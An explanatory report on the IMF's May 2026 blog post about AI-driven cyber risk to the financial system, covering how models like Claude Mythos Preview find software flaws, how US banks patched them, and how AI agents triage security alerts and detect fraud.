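# The IMF's May 2026 view of AI as a defensive tool for financial-sector cybersecurity

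## What did the IMF say in May 2026?

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) is an organization of 191 countries that promotes monetary cooperation and financial stability. On 7 May 2026 it published a short blog essay about artificial intelligence (AI) and the security of the computer systems that banks, payment networks and markets run on. *Financial Stability Risks Mount as Artificial Intelligence Fuels Cyberattacks* (2026) opens by saying that AI is transforming how the financial system copes with weaknesses in its software and reacts to incidents. But it also warns that AI amplifies cyber threats, which "can undermine financial stability when the offensive capabilities of intruders outpace defenses".

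The warning is conditional. The authors give no date or probability, and they name no threshold at which an attacker's lead becomes dangerous. They later write that attackers already have the advantage, but they don't conclude that trouble must follow. They describe how AI-driven attacks "can" shake the financial system and list circumstances that still hold attackers back. They also call AI part of the defense and spend about half the essay on what banks and authorities should do.

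Three IMF staff members wrote the post. The byline preserved on the Arabic reprint, *ارتفاع مخاطر الاستقرار المالي مع تغذية الذكاء الاصطناعي للهجمات السيبرانية* (2026), names Tobias Adrian, the IMF's Financial Counsellor and head of its monetary and capital markets department; Tamas Gaidosch, a senior cyber security expert; and Rangachary Ravikumar, a senior financial sector expert.

### The terms they use

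A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its configuration that an attacker could use. To do harm, the attacker also needs an exploit, which is a working method or program that uses the flaw to break in or cause an outage. The software's maker responds with a patch, a change to the code that removes the flaw. Each bank must then test the patch and install it on its own machines, and until it does, it is exposed to any working exploit for that flaw.

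"Zero-day" has two meanings that usually overlap. An AFP story in The Star, *IMF warns of 'inevitable' AI-powered threats to global financial system*, uses it for vulnerabilities that developers and users did not know about. *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector*, a later IMF paper by Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues (2026), uses a definition in its statistics that is easier to count, covering flaws that someone attacked on or before the day of public disclosure. Either way, the defender starts with no patch or with one that nobody has had time to install.

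Financial stability is the ability of the financial system to keep making payments, taking deposits, lending and trading under stress, even when some things go wrong. In his foreword to the IMF's April 2026 *Global Financial Stability Report*, Adrian wrote that the task for policymakers "is not to predict the next shock" but to keep the system able to absorb stress without amplifying it. The May blog post is easier to understand with that task in mind.

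Adrian, Gaidosch and Ravikumar write that extreme losses from a cyber incident could cause "funding strains" and "raise solvency concerns". The first problem can lead to the second. Suppose a bank holds 10 in cash and 90 in loans, and owes 92 to depositors and other lenders. It is solvent because it owns 8 more than it owes. Then an attack takes its systems down for two days, and frightened depositors ask for 30. The bank is still solvent, but it has a liquidity problem because it doesn't have enough cash to pay them. If nobody will lend it the missing 20, it must sell loans quickly. At 70 cents on the dollar, it has to sell loans worth about 28.6 to raise 20. The loss of 8.6 exceeds the 8 it had to spare, so the bank now owes more than it owns and is insolvent. Economists call this hurried selling a fire sale, and when many banks do it together, they push down the prices each of them gets.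 Theft or repair costs can also reduce a bank's solvency directly, without a run on deposits.

### The argument in order

The post starts from the fact that competing banks run on the same operating systems, rent space from the same cloud companies and send money over the same payment networks. The authors argue that advanced AI models can cut the time and cost of finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, which makes attackers more likely to discover and target weaknesses in several widely used systems at once. Cyber risk then becomes a risk of correlated failures, in which many institutions fail together because they share a program, a provider or a flaw.

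The post's main example is Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the American company Anthropic had just released to a limited group. With its help, even people who weren't experts could discover flaws in all the major operating systems and browsers and turn them into working attacks. The post also cites a restricted cyber version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which rests on the assumption that attacks will grow and that defenders therefore need better tools quickly. These examples are fairly thin support for a claim about banks. A model's abilities under its maker's control are evidence of what attackers may soon be able to do, but much weaker evidence of what they are doing now. The text of the post has no figures on actual attacks.

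The IMF said attackers currently "have the advantage over defenders" because they can discover and exploit vulnerabilities faster than firms can patch and repair them. By this reasoning, the advantage comes from slow repair and has little to do with who has the better AI model. A bank with the same AI as its attacker would still have to test a patch and install it across its machines.

The authors believed attackers were still held back in May 2026 because few people had access to the most capable models and because financial firms use closed, specialized software, which is harder to attack than open-source code that anyone can read. They expected both protections to "erode quickly" as developers train more models, the abilities spread and leaks occur.

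The IMF post then considers the system as a whole. Attacks grow more dangerous as the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities scale up. Finance shares its digital foundations with energy, telecommunications and public services, so an attack can spread from one sector to another. Reliance on a small number of software platforms, cloud providers or AI models also makes any single weakness more damaging. The inclusion of AI models implies that a defensive tool every bank buys from the same company could itself become a common point of failure. According to the post, all this makes cyber risk a potential "macro-financial shock", one that hits finance and the wider economy together. Loss of confidence, disrupted payments, liquidity strains and fire sales could follow "if multiple institutions are affected simultaneously". Such a shock therefore depends on the damage reaching many firms at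 the same time, as well as on the attacker's lead.

The IMF turns to AI as "a critical part of the solution" only after discussing the threat. Financial institutions increasingly use AI to detect threats, prevent fraud, identify vulnerabilities and respond to incidents. It can also catch flaws while programmers are still writing the software. This may be its most valuable use, given what the IMF says about slow repair, because a flaw fixed before release needs no patch. The IMF qualifies the benefits, as it does the threat, saying they will arrive "only if institutions invest in integration, governance, and human oversight".

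The last part of the post says that "defenses will inevitably be breached" and so puts resilience first, by prioritizing containing the damage, recovering fast and keeping critical functions going. It calls for supervisors to test for resilience and for governments to cooperate across borders, with particular attention to emerging and developing economies, where money for defense is scarcer.

### How much weight the post carries

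The IMF works on cyber risk by publishing research, reviewing its members' economies and financial systems (surveillance), and giving national authorities training and technical help (capacity development). It does not supervise banks, and its publications in this field are advice. Some are backed by more research and review than others.

A blog post is the least formal kind of IMF publication. The IMF describes its blog as a forum for the views of staff and officials, which "do not necessarily represent" those of the IMF and its Executive Board, where the member countries' directors sit.

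The IMF published a more substantial staff Note on AI and cybersecurity, 20 pages long with references, on 30 June 2026. The three people who wrote the blog post worked on it with Marina Moretti and Mahvash Qureshi, and they thank eight people for comments. The series is meant to get short analyses to member countries quickly, and it carries the same kind of disclaimer as the blog. Adrian and colleagues are slightly less optimistic about defense in the Note than they were in the May post. They warn that AI-enabled defenses "may not fully offset these risks", because good data, well-integrated systems and sound governance are unevenly spread across firms and countries.

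The *Global Financial Stability Report* carries the most weight of the three. IMF staff publish it twice a year, after the Executive Directors have discussed it and commented on it. They discussed the April 2026 edition (IMF, *Global Financial Stability Report*, 2026) on 6 April. Two years earlier, the report included a chapter on cyber risk by Barbosa, Chen, Ravikumar and five colleagues. Even this report does not formally represent the IMF's views. According to the preface to the IMF's *Global Financial Stability Report* (2025), its analysis should not be attributed to the IMF, its Executive Directors or their national authorities. "The IMF warns" is therefore loose shorthand for all three documents, which differ mainly in how much evidence and scrutiny they have behind them.

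Still, the post deserves more weight than three people's opinion, because Adrian heads the department that produces the *Global Financial Stability Report* and the IMF's later publications have taken the same position. In *How Central Banks Can Contain Financial Stability Risks as AI Accelerates Change*, published in July, Adrian (2026) advised authorities to invest in defensive AI "within clear guardrails". In *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks*, published in October, Vamvakidis and Wu (2026) presented the new stability report and counted cyberattacks among three growing risks, with a link to the May post. They wrote that frontier AI could accelerate both attacks and defenses.

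The October report's warning was also conditional. *IMF呼吁采取行动防范三大金融稳定风险* (耿 and 刘, 2026), a dispatch for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, reports the IMF's view that the three risks need not threaten stability by themselves but can become systemic if weaknesses in financial markets amplify them. The danger from cyberattacks therefore depended on how fragile the markets they might hit were, whereas in May it had depended on whether intruders or defenders moved faster. Cyber risk did not get its own chapter this time. *Coming Soon* (IMF, 2026) lists two analytical chapters, one on hedge funds and one on tokenization, the issuing of financial assets as digital tokens.

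### What the headlines left out

Much of the press presented the post as a warning of crisis. City AM's *IMF warns AI cyberattacks could trigger global financial crisis* and Croft's (2026) *IMF says AI cyber attacks could cause a global financial crisis* are typical. Computer Weekly's *AI cyber attack threatens global financial crisis, warns International Monetary Fund* omits the "could". The words "financial crisis" do not occur in the post. They are not an absurd paraphrase, because disrupted payments and fire sales at many institutions at once would look much like a crisis, and two of the three headlines present it only as a possibility. But the coverage left out the "when", and with it most of the material on defense.

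City AM, which called the post a "report", mentioned AI as a defensive tool only near the end of its story. Croft gave the subject one short paragraph. Computer Weekly correctly identified a blog post by senior officials, but reported that Mythos needed integration, governance and human oversight to be useful, whereas the authors had said this about defensive AI in general. AFP's story left out defensive AI entirely, including banks' use of it to protect themselves. Its headline in The Star called AI-powered threats to the global financial system "inevitable", but the authors had used that word for breaches of defenses, as a reason to prepare for recovery.

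Other reporters covered the same text better that day. Roland (2026), in *IMF says Anthropic's Mythos AI model poses cyber threats*, a report for the regulatory news service MLex, kept the condition that the danger arises when intruders' capabilities exceed defenses, and did so in the opening sentence. PYMNTS's *IMF Recommends New Resilience Standards to Counter AI Cyberattacks* led with the policy advice, correctly described the text as a post, and included the recommendation to invest in defensive AI.

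Some of the alarm associated with the IMF comes from statements made on other occasions. In April its head, Kristalina Georgieva, warned that the global financial system was not ready for AI-driven cyber threats, as AFP recalled in its story. The same month, Adrian described AI as a tool usable "for good and for bad", in remarks that appear in Bloomberg's *IMF Urges Nations to Stay at Frontier of Mounting AI Risks* (2026). Georgieva made the starkest remark five weeks after the post, when she said that models like Mythos "can be used to destroy the financial system". Stan (2026) reported the remark on 12 June in *IMF chief warns advanced AI models like Mythos*.

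## How does AI help banks find weaknesses in their own systems?

Banks were looking for flaws in their software long before language models existed. They run scanners, which compare code and settings with lists of known mistakes, and they hire penetration testers, who try to break into a system and report how far they got. Software makers also use fuzzers, which feed a program millions of random inputs and watch for crashes. A language-model agent, an AI model that can run programs and act on the results, can take over parts of all this work. It helps most with reading the code and noticing flaws, and least with the final step of installing a patch without breaking anything.

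### From reading code to installing a patch

A large bank runs more code than its staff could read. Automated scanners check it quickly but find only the kinds of mistakes they have rules for. Human reviewers understand what the code should do, but they are slow and expensive, so much of the code is never read closely. An AI agent can review large amounts of code and take into account what it is meant to do. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers at Anthropic did this. The model first rated each file in a program from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain an interesting flaw. A file of fixed constants would get a 1, and a file that processed raw data from the internet or checked users' logins would get a 5. Many copies of the model then worked in parallel, each on a different file, in a sealed environment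 with no internet connection. Their instructions amounted to one paragraph asking them to find a vulnerability.

Alenka Grealish of the research firm Celent pointed out in American Banker's *'Knock on wood'* that models like Mythos can even read COBOL, the decades-old language behind many core banking systems.

The agent next guesses what could go wrong. A fuzzer instead relies on luck and volume, so it can miss a flaw that only a very unusual input triggers. Mythos found such a flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used program for handling video. The program kept a count of the pieces in each video frame, and one number in that count also served as the marker for "no piece here". Ordinary videos never came near that number. Automated tools had run the faulty line five million times without catching the problem, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), its announcement of a program for defenders.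 Someone reading the code who understands both uses of the number can see the conflict without running the program.

Someone then has to test the guess. With scanners, the bank's staff often have to do this, working through a long list of possible flaws to rule out false alarms. The agent tests the guess itself by trying out the flaw, much as a penetration tester would. It runs the program, adds debugging code, and refines or drops the guess. It then reports either that it found nothing or that it found a flaw, with steps for reproducing it.

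Carlini and colleagues had a tool that almost perfectly separates real memory errors, in which a program reads or writes data in the wrong place, from false ones. They sent the makers of the Firefox browser 112 flaws found by an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, and all of them proved real. Banks shouldn't expect the same accuracy for other kinds of flaws. A mistake in the rules for approving a payment, for example, may never cause a crash that the tool could detect, so a person has to decide whether the program is doing the wrong thing.

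Once the bank knows which flaws are real, it must decide which to fix first. Anthropic had another copy of the model read each report and judge whether the flaw was real and interesting, to filter out flaws that affect almost nobody. Human contractors then reviewed 198 reports and gave the same severity rating as the model in 89 percent of them.

A larger check had worse results. Anthropic's May progress report, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), covers 1,752 flaws in open-source software that Mythos had rated high or critical. Six outside security firms examined most of them, and Anthropic examined the rest. They judged 1,587 of the flaws (90.6 percent) to be real, but only 1,094 (62.4 percent) to be serious enough for a high or critical rating, so more than a quarter were real but overrated. A bank could use such ratings to decide which flaws to fix first, but people would still need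 to check them.

Rating flaws one at a time can also mislead. For example, one program might reveal the names of internal accounts, another might let one of those accounts read a file it doesn't need, and that file might contain a payment-system password. Each flaw might get a low score and wait months for repair, but together they would let an outsider reach the payment system. Good penetration testers look for such paths, but they have limited time and must keep many details in mind. Several of the people who spoke about the banks' tests for Reuters' *Anthropic's Mythos sends US banks rushing to plug cyber holes* (2026) said Mythos was expert at combining lower-risk flaws into a high-risk one. A bank can therefore no longer assume that a minor flaw is safe to leave alone.

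Scanners mostly just report weaknesses and leave a programmer to write the patch, but a language model can draft the patch too. Anthropic sells Claude Security, a tool that scans a company's code and proposes fixes. In its first three weeks, customers used the Opus 4.7 model to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities. This was faster than open-source software gets repaired, largely because, Anthropic said, the companies were fixing their own code and didn't have to wait for volunteers. The figure isn't a success rate, because Anthropic did not say how many proposed fixes customers rejected. It also did not say what the work cost.

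The bank can check a patch by repeating the steps that reproduced the flaw. If they still crash the program, the patch has failed. If they don't, the bank knows that the patch blocks that attack, but not whether it has introduced another flaw or broken something customers use. Tal Kollender, who heads the security company Remedio, told American Banker that patches sometimes introduce new vulnerabilities. A firm that installs a patch in a hurry may have to remove it and remain exposed until a replacement is ready.

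Installing patches has changed least. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell's memo to companies, *Treasury Secretary and Federal Reserve Chair Warn Bank CEOs About Cybersecurity Risks* (2026), lists what installation requires: a complete and current inventory of devices and applications, enough trained people to test and install patches on time, and records that show where gaps remain. A model can help write the inventory or sort the queue of patches, but it cannot give a bank a spare payment system to run while the main one is offline. Sumeet Chabria of the consultancy ThoughtLinks wants banks to automate installation and cut it "from days to minutes" where they can, but Kollender's warning applies most strongly to this step.

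### Removing flaws before release

The IMF says AI can catch flaws before software is released, which matters most for components that many institutions share. Suppose 500 banks use the same component. If someone discovers a flaw after release, its maker writes one patch, but each bank has to test and install it, and the slowest banks stay exposed the longest. If the maker's own AI review catches the flaw before release, none of the banks has to patch it, and attackers never get the chance to use it against all 500. The IMF post says that such gains in widely used infrastructure can "meaningfully reduce systemic exposure".

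A bank's security can depend heavily on software that no bank wrote. For example, Mythos found a flaw in wolfSSL, an open-source package of cryptography code that billions of devices use to secure their connections. The flaw would have let an attacker forge certificates, the digital documents that prove a website is genuine, and run a fake bank website that looked legitimate to customers. wolfSSL's maker has since patched the flaw.

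There is less evidence that AI can prevent flaws than that it can find them in existing code. Anthropic's counts mostly cover software already in use. Carlini and colleagues expect that, in the long run, defenders will "fix bugs before new code ever ships". Prevention will be hard to measure even if it works, because a flaw that never reaches a release leaves no public record. It also does nothing for the old code already running in banks, which kept them busy for most of 2026.

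Banks also depend on suppliers to do this work. JPMorganChase's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, told investors in April that banks were "rather well-protected", but that this wasn't true of everything they rely on. Ryan Hildebrand of Bankwell Bank told American Banker that the industry should focus on the companies that run banks' core processing and online services, and that conversations with them had "barely started". By November, one of those companies, FIS, had moved to monthly security patches and was more than doubling its spending on cybersecurity, according to Wong (2026) in *FIS rolls out monthly security patches as Mythos exposes hidden flaws*. Monthly patches speed up repairs, but FIS's clients still have to install each one.

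### What Anthropic released, and to whom

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it would not make the model generally available. Instead, it gave selected defenders access through Project Glasswing so they could find and fix flaws in critical software before other developers' models reached similar ability. The project's eleven outside launch partners were mostly technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft. JPMorganChase was the only bank. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

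By then the model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws. The best known was in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security that many organizations use for firewalls. The 27-year-old flaw let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD by connecting to it over the network. It came from two small errors in the code that tracks which data has arrived. The first was a missing check, which was harmless by itself. But an extreme value that got past the missing check could make two contradictory conditions appear true at once, and the program then ran code containing the second error, which should have been unreachable. OpenBSD's developers have fixed the flaw.

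Anthropic spent less than $20,000 on about a thousand runs searching OpenBSD. The runs uncovered the 27-year-old flaw and produced several dozen other findings, at a cost of no more than a few hundred dollars per finding. The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost under $50, but Carlini and colleagues point out that nobody could have known in advance which run that would be.

To measure how much better one model is than another, the Anthropic team ran several models on the same set of roughly a thousand open-source projects, taken from a collection that developers use for fuzzing. Each model got one attempt at each of about 7,000 entry points, the places where a program accepts input, and the researchers graded the worst crash it caused on a scale from 1 to 5. Two earlier models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, each caused between 150 and 175 crashes at level 1, about 100 at level 2, and one at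 level 3. Mythos caused 595 crashes at levels 1 and 2 combined, a handful at levels 3 and 4, and ten at level 5, which means complete control over what the program does next.

The comparison between models is fair because the targets and the number of attempts were the same. It is less useful for judging how safe a program is after Mythos has searched it, because nobody knows how many flaws those projects contain, or therefore what share the model missed. The test also measures only how well models find flaws. A bank deciding whether to rely on AI for repair would want to know how often the proposed patches work, which the 2,100 patches from Claude Security do not show.

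OpenAI followed soon after with GPT-5.4-Cyber and GPT-5.5-Cyber, versions of its models for security work. Adrian and colleagues describe these models as broadly similar to Mythos in ability. OpenAI offered GPT-5.5-Cyber only to defenders it had decided to trust. In principle, a bank without access to Mythos could therefore apply to OpenAI instead.

Access to Mythos widened over the year, with one interruption. On 2 June, Anthropic announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it would add about 150 organizations to the original 50 or so. Kobie (2026) reports in *Bank of America hired 1,000 security consultants to address Mythos-spotted flaws* that the US government also banned exports of the model, then lifted the ban three weeks later. In October, Anthropic opened a broader program with three levels of access for security professionals, which covers newer models such as Claude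 Mythos 5.1 and includes the existing Glasswing members.

### What the banks did

On the day of the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell held a short-notice meeting at the Treasury in Washington with the heads of some of the largest US banks. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* reported that the chiefs of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs were summoned, and that Dimon could not attend. Most of the executives were already in town for other meetings, according to a source in *Bessent, Powell warned bank CEOs about Anthropic model risks, sources say* (Azhar, Méndez and Thomas, 2026).

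The officials told the banks to take Mythos seriously and to run it on their own systems, which is good evidence that the US authorities saw the model as a defensive tool as well as a danger, a month before the IMF published the same view. They did not raise any specific threat to financial institutions, according to people who described the meeting in Insurance Journal's *Wall Street Banks Try Out Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), which carries a Bloomberg report, so the meeting is not evidence that anyone was using such a model to attack banks.

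Goldman Sachs, Citigroup, Bank of America and Morgan Stanley were soon testing Mythos alongside JPMorganChase. By 12 May the banks were fixing the flaws it found, which sources told Reuters numbered from several hundred to several thousand and were of low to moderate severity. The banks had to work faster than they had ever considered, in some cases patching in days what they might once have left for weeks. They were also under pressure to replace aging software that its makers no longer supported. Two sources said the work could force banks to take systems offline more often. The big banks shared some of what they learned with smaller banks that had no access to the model.

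Banks had to prepare before they could use the model. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike, a security company in Project Glasswing, told Reuters that his team spent "a solid entire weekend" working out how to use it before looking for flaws. Some repairs would also be slow. Alexandra Mousavizadeh, who heads the research firm Evident, said that big banks had told her they would need a year to create the necessary updates. Her firm argued in *Much ado about Mythos* that the structures that slow a bank's repairs will also slow its other uses of AI.

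In October, Bank of America's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, told CNBC that the bank had brought in 1,000 contractors in the second quarter to help with patching, in addition to 3,000 staff in that area, and that the contractors were still there (Slashdot, *Bank of America Hired 1,000 Contractors to Patch Software Flaws*, 2026). The work covered the bank's own code and its vendors' code. AI made flaws easier to find and, at least for a while, created more work for people.

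Moynihan's cost figure of a "couple hundred million plus" covered both the patching and anti-money-laundering compliance work, and he did not say how much went to each, as CBINEWS's *美国银行为修补Mythos发现的漏洞，招募1000名合同工* (2026) points out. Some reports said that the patching had added hundreds of millions of dollars to the bank's third-quarter expenses. Moynihan expected the cost to fall over time.

These accounts show that large banks found problems to fix and spent heavily on the work, but not how much safer the banks became. Moynihan gave no count of flaws found and fixed, and Reuters' figures come from unnamed sources. The only bank result in Anthropic's own progress report concerns fraud. Mythos helped a partner bank stop a false wire transfer of $1.5 million.

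### Was it marketing?

The New York Times' *Bessent and Powell’s A.I. Anxiety* noted that week that some skeptics called the restricted release fearmongering or marketing. They had reason to be suspicious, because Anthropic sells the model it described as dangerous, at five times the price of its most capable widely available one, and a warning that attackers will soon have similar tools also gives customers a reason to buy. Outsiders could check little at first, because over 99 percent of the flaws had no patch yet and Anthropic kept the details secret. None of Anthropic's published examples came from a bank's own systems.

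Anthropic tried to make itself accountable by publishing hashes, or short digital fingerprints, of its unpublished reports. When it releases a report, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the document existed in April and hasn't changed since. This guards against inventing discoveries afterward, but before a report is released, its hash can't show that the flaw is real or serious.

Checks by other organizations soon eased much of the suspicion. Mozilla patched 271 vulnerabilities that Mythos had found in Firefox, over ten times as many as Mozilla had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6. According to American Banker's *Anthropic frees Mythos partners to share cyber findings*, the security company Palo Alto Networks published 26 vulnerabilities in a single advisory on 13 May, when it usually published fewer than five a month. Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many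 websites, found 2,000 bugs in its own systems and judged that the model raised false alarms at a lower rate than human testers did. The UK government's AI Security Institute separately confirmed the model's unusual ability in simulated attacks. Most of these organizations got early access from Anthropic, but companies have little to gain from announcing nonexistent flaws in their own products.

Mozilla's technology chief, Bobby Holley, said in April that his team had found no type of flaw that people could spot and Mythos could not. He added that they had also seen no flaw that a top human researcher would have missed, CBINEWS reports. This may not matter much to a bank, which has millions of lines of code and can hire few researchers of that quality. A tool that matches them and works through the night is still valuable.

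Doubts about whether the model works have faded, but banks still object to the cost. In December they were growing frustrated with paying AI companies to protect them from AI-powered threats, according to PYMNTS's *Banks Grow Weary Over Cost of AI-Powered Threat Protections* (2026). Dimon, whose bank had been the first to join Project Glasswing, compared it to "buying a fire extinguisher from the arsonists".

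## How does AI help banks detect and respond to attacks?

Patching never fixes every vulnerability, and an intruder with a stolen password may not need one, so banks also have to detect break-ins and thefts as they happen. In their June 2026 Note, Adrian and colleagues list five defensive functions that AI supports: threat detection and monitoring; identity and fraud defense; incident response and recovery; vulnerability discovery and secure software design; and risk reporting. Vulnerability discovery mostly happens before an attack, while the other four help a bank during an attack or show its managers how exposed it is. The Note draws on the IMF's surveillance and contacts with financial institutions, but includes no measurements of how well these tools work.

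### One intrusion, from login to recovery

A criminal could buy the password of an employee in a bank's loans department and log in at two in the morning without installing any malware. According to Adrian and colleagues, the vast majority of recently detected attacks used no malware, and the intruders moved through the victims' systems by routes those systems allowed.

A threat detection system reads records of logins, network connections and opened files from the bank's computers. Simple rules catch fixed patterns, like ten wrong passwords in a row. A machine-learning system learns what is normal for each account and scores new events by how unusual they are. For example, an employee's first login at night, from a device they have never used, could push the score past a threshold and trigger an alert. People decide which records to collect and where to set the threshold.

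An analyst in the bank's security operations center, the team that watches its systems, then triages the alert, either closing it or passing it on for deeper investigation. Much of this work is fetching information. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes 14 months of fieldwork in a large university's security operations center, where two of the researchers worked as analysts. To handle a typical alert, an analyst checked whether an outside internet address had a bad reputation, searched the logs for the internal machine that had contacted it, and then looked up that machine's name and, from that, its owner. Each search depended on the previous result. The researchers built an AI agent that ran all of these searches and drafted a report, but left the verdict to the analyst.

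Many odd logins are harmless. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on recorded company data. One alert involved seven successful logins to a mail account in three minutes, and the first agent concluded that an attacker was running a script. A second agent objected that there were no failed logins and none from outside the network, and that a mail program reconnecting would look the same. A third agent weighed both views and correctly closed the alert. This team of agents took 12.7 seconds per investigation on average.

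At our imaginary bank, the agent finds that the account has started opening files on servers the employee has never used. The next step is to isolate the intruder by suspending the account, ending its open sessions and cutting the laptop off from the network. AI can work out which machines are affected and propose what to isolate. A person approves the plan, unless the bank lets the system act by itself.

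During recovery, AI can trace everything a compromised account touched and suggest what to restore first. People still have to check that the backups are clean and decide when customers can safely use the service again. AI therefore saves the most time on triage and less on restoration, where the bank has to copy data back and test it.

### Why minutes matter

The first machine an intruder reaches is rarely the target, so the intruder has to spread to others in the same network. Security specialists call this lateral movement, and breakout time is how long an intruder takes to start it after getting in. In 2025, breakout time averaged 29 minutes for criminal intrusions, a figure the IMF Note takes from CrowdStrike (2026). The fastest breakout took 27 seconds, and in one intrusion data theft began within four minutes.

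Suppose the login alert appears after two minutes, waits in a queue for half an hour and takes an analyst 20 minutes to investigate. The bank can isolate the laptop after 52 minutes, but by then the average intruder has already moved to other systems. If an AI agent investigates immediately and an analyst needs five minutes to check its work, the bank can act after about eight minutes, mostly because the alert no longer waits in a queue.

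CrowdStrike sells security products, so it benefits when customers believe they must respond faster. It also reported a 65 percent increase in speed since 2024, which the IMF Note misstated as a 65 percent reduction in time. A 65 percent increase in speed reduces the time by about 39 percent, from roughly 48 minutes to 29.

Defenders have often been far slower than this. *CORTEX* (2025) cites a report by IBM, another seller of security products, which put the time to identify and contain a breach at 241 days. Faster triage can shorten that time only if a system has already raised an alert.

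### Ten thousand false alarms

Detection is difficult mainly because attacks are rare. Suppose a bank records 10 million events a day, of which 10 are malicious, and its detector catches 99 percent of malicious events and wrongly flags only 0.1 percent of harmless ones. The detector would raise about 10 true alerts and about 10,000 false ones, so only about one alert in 1,000 would be real. At ten minutes per alert, the bank would need more than 200 analysts working eight-hour shifts to review a day's alerts.

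*The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) recounts that Axelsson worked out this base-rate problem long before language models. The paper also cites observations from a security center that received 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day. Only 0.01 percent were true attacks, or about 2 to 13 a day. Another 27 percent were failed attempts, and 49 percent correctly matched activity that had a legitimate business reason.

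Because of these numbers, a detector's test results are easy to misread. Saju and Azim (2026), in *Toward Autonomous SOC Operations*, combined three language models into a detector that wrongly flagged 12 percent of harmless events. They tested it on 20,000 log entries, 40 percent of which were critical, so most of its alerts were correct. At the imaginary bank, the same error rate would produce 1.2 million false alerts a day.

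Triage can help because it adds evidence. After the first alert, the odds of an attack are about 1 to 1,000. Suppose the agent then finds that the account has opened dozens of unfamiliar servers, and that this happens 500 times as often in intrusions as in ordinary work. The odds rise to about 1 to 2, which is high enough to justify an analyst's review. If the agent finds a routine explanation instead, the odds fall and the agent can close the alert.

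Whether agents do this reliably depends heavily on their design. Tsegai and colleagues gave five common designs 1,247 alerts, of which 225 came from attacks. Each design missed at least 40.4 percent of the attack alerts. The most serious error was treating an empty search as evidence that an alert was harmless, when the agent may only have searched in the wrong place. Four of the designs dismissed at least 88 percent of attack alerts when their searches for surrounding activity found nothing. Asking an agent to review its own work made the results worse. In one design, the review corrected 16 wrong decisions but made 79 right ones wrong.

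The researchers then built the three-agent system that handled the mail alert. The second agent received the evidence but not the first agent's reasoning, and the third required stronger evidence to close an alert than the common designs did. This system missed 3.1 percent of attack alerts and wrongly passed on 12 of the 1,022 harmless ones. At those rates, it would reduce the imaginary bank's 10,000 daily false alerts to about 120 and usually keep all the true ones. At the study's cost of 11 cents per alert, the bank would pay about $1,100 a day.

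A real bank should expect worse results from the same system. Nearly all the attack alerts in the test came from outsiders scanning a website for weak points, an early and noisy stage of an attack. Only five came from other activity, and the system missed four. That is too few to draw a conclusion from, but activity inside the network is what a bank most needs to catch. The overall miss rate was also above 2 percent, which *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of the field, gives as the typical limit for working systems. However, the tests mainly used GPT-4.1, now an old model, and newer ones may do better.

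Two of the limits will remain even with better models. Triage starts with an alert, so it can't find an attack that the detector missed. An agent also lacks knowledge that nobody has written down. At the university, the AI marked 40 alerts as uncertain, and analysts closed 26 of them as harmless. Fifteen of the 26 involved a kind of private network tunnel that students often set up. Every experienced analyst knew this, but the agent had nowhere to look it up. A bank could reduce this problem by giving its agents records of staff roles and planned maintenance.

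### Fraud and risk reporting

Fraud systems have the same problem of rare events, but they analyze customers and payments. They use login and device details, amounts, recipients and the timing of transfers to score how likely it is that a criminal has taken over an account or that money is moving illegally. A bank can let a payment through if it scores low, and ask the customer for more proof or hold the payment if it scores higher. People investigate the held payments, talk to customers and decide what to report to the authorities.

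The best central-bank evidence comes from *Project Hertha*, a joint experiment by the Bank of England and the Innovation Hub of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks. It tested whether the operator of a payment system, who sees transfers between all banks, could help each bank spot money laundering. The experiment used artificial data on 1.8 million accounts and 308 million transactions, with 2,000 simulated laundering schemes. By flagging the riskiest 1 percent of accounts, banks working alone found 44 percent of the illicit ones, and the payment system operator alone found 39 percent. Banks that also used the operator's risk scores found 49 percent, a 12 percent improvement over banks working alone. For types of scheme that the models had not seen before, the improvement was 26 percent.

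The BIS Innovation Hub called the improvement material but small. Half of the illicit accounts still went undetected, and the data did not include businesses. The experiment also found that models trained on confirmed cases did much better than models that only looked for unusual activity, even when the type of scheme was new. In the payment data, the trained models found 39 percent of illicit accounts, while those without past cases to learn from found only 6 percent, and between 92 and 95 percent of the accounts they flagged were false alarms. These results count against an assumption behind much of the enthusiasm for AI detection, that a system can find new crimes by looking for anything unusual. Unusual customers are common, and few of them are criminals. The same may be true of unusual logins, though the experiment did not cover them.

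In risk reporting, which is slower work, an AI system reads records of incidents, unpatched machines and suppliers, and turns them into risk measures, attack scenarios and summaries for the board. Directors decide how much risk to accept and what to spend. Supervisors can use similar tools to look at many institutions. Adrian and colleagues cite the BIS's Project Raven, which develops AI-based tools to help authorities assess how mature a financial system's cybersecurity and operational resilience are.

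### Measured effects on speed

The most rigorous study of AI triage, *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025), comes from Microsoft, which sells the AI agent tested. In the experiment, 167 outside security analysts sorted emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious, either with or without the agent. Analysts with the agent found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute in the best case, which assumed that the agent made no mistakes. With a less accurate agent and more malicious mail, the gain was about threefold.

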